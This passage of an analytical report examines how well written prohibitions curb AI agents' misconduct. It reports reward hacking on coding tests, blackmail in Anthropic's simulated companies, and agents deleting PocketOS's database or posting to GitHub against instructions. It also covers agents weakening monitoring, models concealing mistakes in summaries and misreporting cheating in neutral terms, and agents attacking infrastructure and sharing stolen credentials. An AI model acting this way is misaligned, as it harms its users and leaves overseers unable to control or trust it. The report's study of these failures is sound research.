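The plain prohibition, which did not mention being watched, worked best. Sonnet solved 28 of 30 unaltered tasks with the prohibition and 29 without it, so it did not noticeably harm Sonnet's honest work. When Ghosh later repeated the test without an added sentence, Sonnet cheated on 24 tasks, so the original 22 was not a fluke.

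This is the best recent evidence that a model can follow a single written rule even when its task rewards breaking it. But it covers one model, and the rule named the one kind of cheating that the model used. A developer has to know in advance which shortcut the agent will find to write such a rule. Broader rules seem to work less well. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on games. Each model cheated less when the prompt told it to follow the rules, and even less when the prompt banned hacking and unintended behaviour, but none stopped completely. Raising the stakes in the prompt made little difference.

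Cheating rates of zero may also reflect easy tests. *Every Model Cheats* describes the Reward Hacking Benchmark, in which the newest Claude models never used the available exploits. But according to Rogero, one of the benchmark's key findings was that models that behave well on its standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. METR found something similar in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one test.

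### Blackmail in a simulated company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would do serious harm to reach a goal or avoid being replaced. They placed models in simulated companies where, for example, an agent could blackmail an executive. Directly prohibiting harmful acts made them less common but did not eliminate them.

These scenarios were built to leave an agent few good options, so they show what models could do under unusual pressure, not how often they do it at work. They are also hard to repeat fairly now that they are public. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of them, one about blackmail and one about passing a company's confidential files to a competitor, and found no harmful acts in 48 runs.

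That is encouraging, but the replication had only three runs for each of 16 combinations of conditions, and some of the blackmail runs hit a length limit before the agent had stated its decision. Newer models may also have seen the published scenarios or discussions of them in training. *Narration-of-Thought* acknowledges that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. The replication also can't show whether prohibitions work better than they did in 2025, because the agents committed no harmful acts for a prohibition to reduce.

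### When agents broke instructions at work

Incidents outside experiments can have several causes, each needing a different remedy, though people often describe them as an AI ignoring its orders.

When an agent was working on Summer Yue's email inbox in February 2026, the instruction dropped out of its context, much as the order to ask before deleting files dropped out of the summary in the earlier example. Keeping the rule in an instruction file might have helped, but better training in obedience would not have.

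Models can also add instructions when they summarise their own work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model was summarising its progress on a coding task when it added unrelated text about being free of the roles that bind other chatbots. The model then went back to work and OpenAI saw no difference in its behaviour, so the headline makes the incident sound worse than the evidence does. Other cases in the disclosure are more worrying, because models added instructions to their summaries that served to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour.

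In other incidents, the agent apparently had the rule and broke it. The South African news site IT-Online reported that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS, despite explicit instructions against destructive actions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a model built for long tasks had posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, against its instructions. Repeating such a rule more firmly may help, as it did for Sonnet, but giving the agent an account that can't delete the database makes more sense.

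Instructions can also be too loose. According to IT-Online, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that coding agents had twice interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken internal monitoring.

After incidents like these, people often ask the agent why it acted as it did, and its answer can read like a confession. The model produces that answer the way it produces any other text, by continuing a conversation that now includes the damage and an angry question. An apology that admits to ignoring the rules is a likely continuation whatever caused the mistake, so it isn't evidence of a motive.

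An agent's account of what it did is more useful, because someone can check it against the log. When Ghosh asked for a final report after each of 55 cases of cheating, the agent named the special case every time. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cases. In the tests by Ozer and Nti, the agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating runs, but explained it clearly in only 30% of the reports. In several reports, they described the altered result in neutral terms, such as "compatibility value".

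A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of how it will act during a task. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of the coding runs.

It is just as hard to tell from incident reports how common the problem is. Projects such as the Loss of Control Observatory collect reported cases, so their totals depend on how many people use agents and how many report what happened. If use triples and agents break rules at the same rate, incidents will triple. Reports may rise even faster once journalists start looking for such stories, while companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their own incidents.

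Checking a collection of ordinary sessions gives a better idea of how often agents misbehave. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for cases where agents exaggerated their success or weakened monitoring and review. According to Rogero, it found high rates of both in one collection and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. That figure depends on how the researchers defined severe behaviour, and it includes behaviour that broke no stated instruction.

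### The hundredfold drop at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were running in ExploitGym, not ChatGPT, when they attacked Hugging Face. ExploitGym is an evaluation of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during that evaluation, and found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

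A harness is the software around a model that determines such things as which tools the model has and how it receives their results. OpenAI's figure combines the effects of the harness and the system prompt, so it doesn't show how much the written instructions contributed. If the two effects multiply, a hundredfold drop could come from a tenfold reduction from each, or almost entirely from a harness that gives the model less opportunity to do damage. To separate them, researchers would also have to test the production prompt in the evaluation harness and the evaluation prompt in the production harness.

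CyberScoop and IT-Online both quote the figure, but they take it from OpenAI's report, so neither independently confirms it. The word "can" also leaves it unclear whether this was a typical drop or the largest one.

The other experiments make it plausible that the system prompt contributed a lot. The right wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of problems, and a single sentence cut the number of tasks on which Sonnet cheated from 22 to 1. But on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate by less than a fifth. An agent in a long cybersecurity evaluation is more like the SWE-bench agents, which worked through many files with several tools, than like a model solving one small problem.

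Changing the environment can also greatly reduce cheating. *Every Model Cheats* reports that making the test environment harder to exploit reduced exploits by 87.7% in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks.

Stronger system prompts also seem to offer some protection against attackers. In a 2026 study by Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh, cited by IT-Online, a stricter security prompt reduced the success rate of single-message attacks on a coding agent from 19.48% to 2.60%. Attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 46.88% of the time, down from 75%.

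Even if the full hundredfold drop holds in practice, the number of remaining cases depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If agents compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs before and 0.1% afterwards, 10,000 runs would still include about ten such cases. In July, the agents also passed messages and stolen credentials to one another, so one agent's success could help many others.
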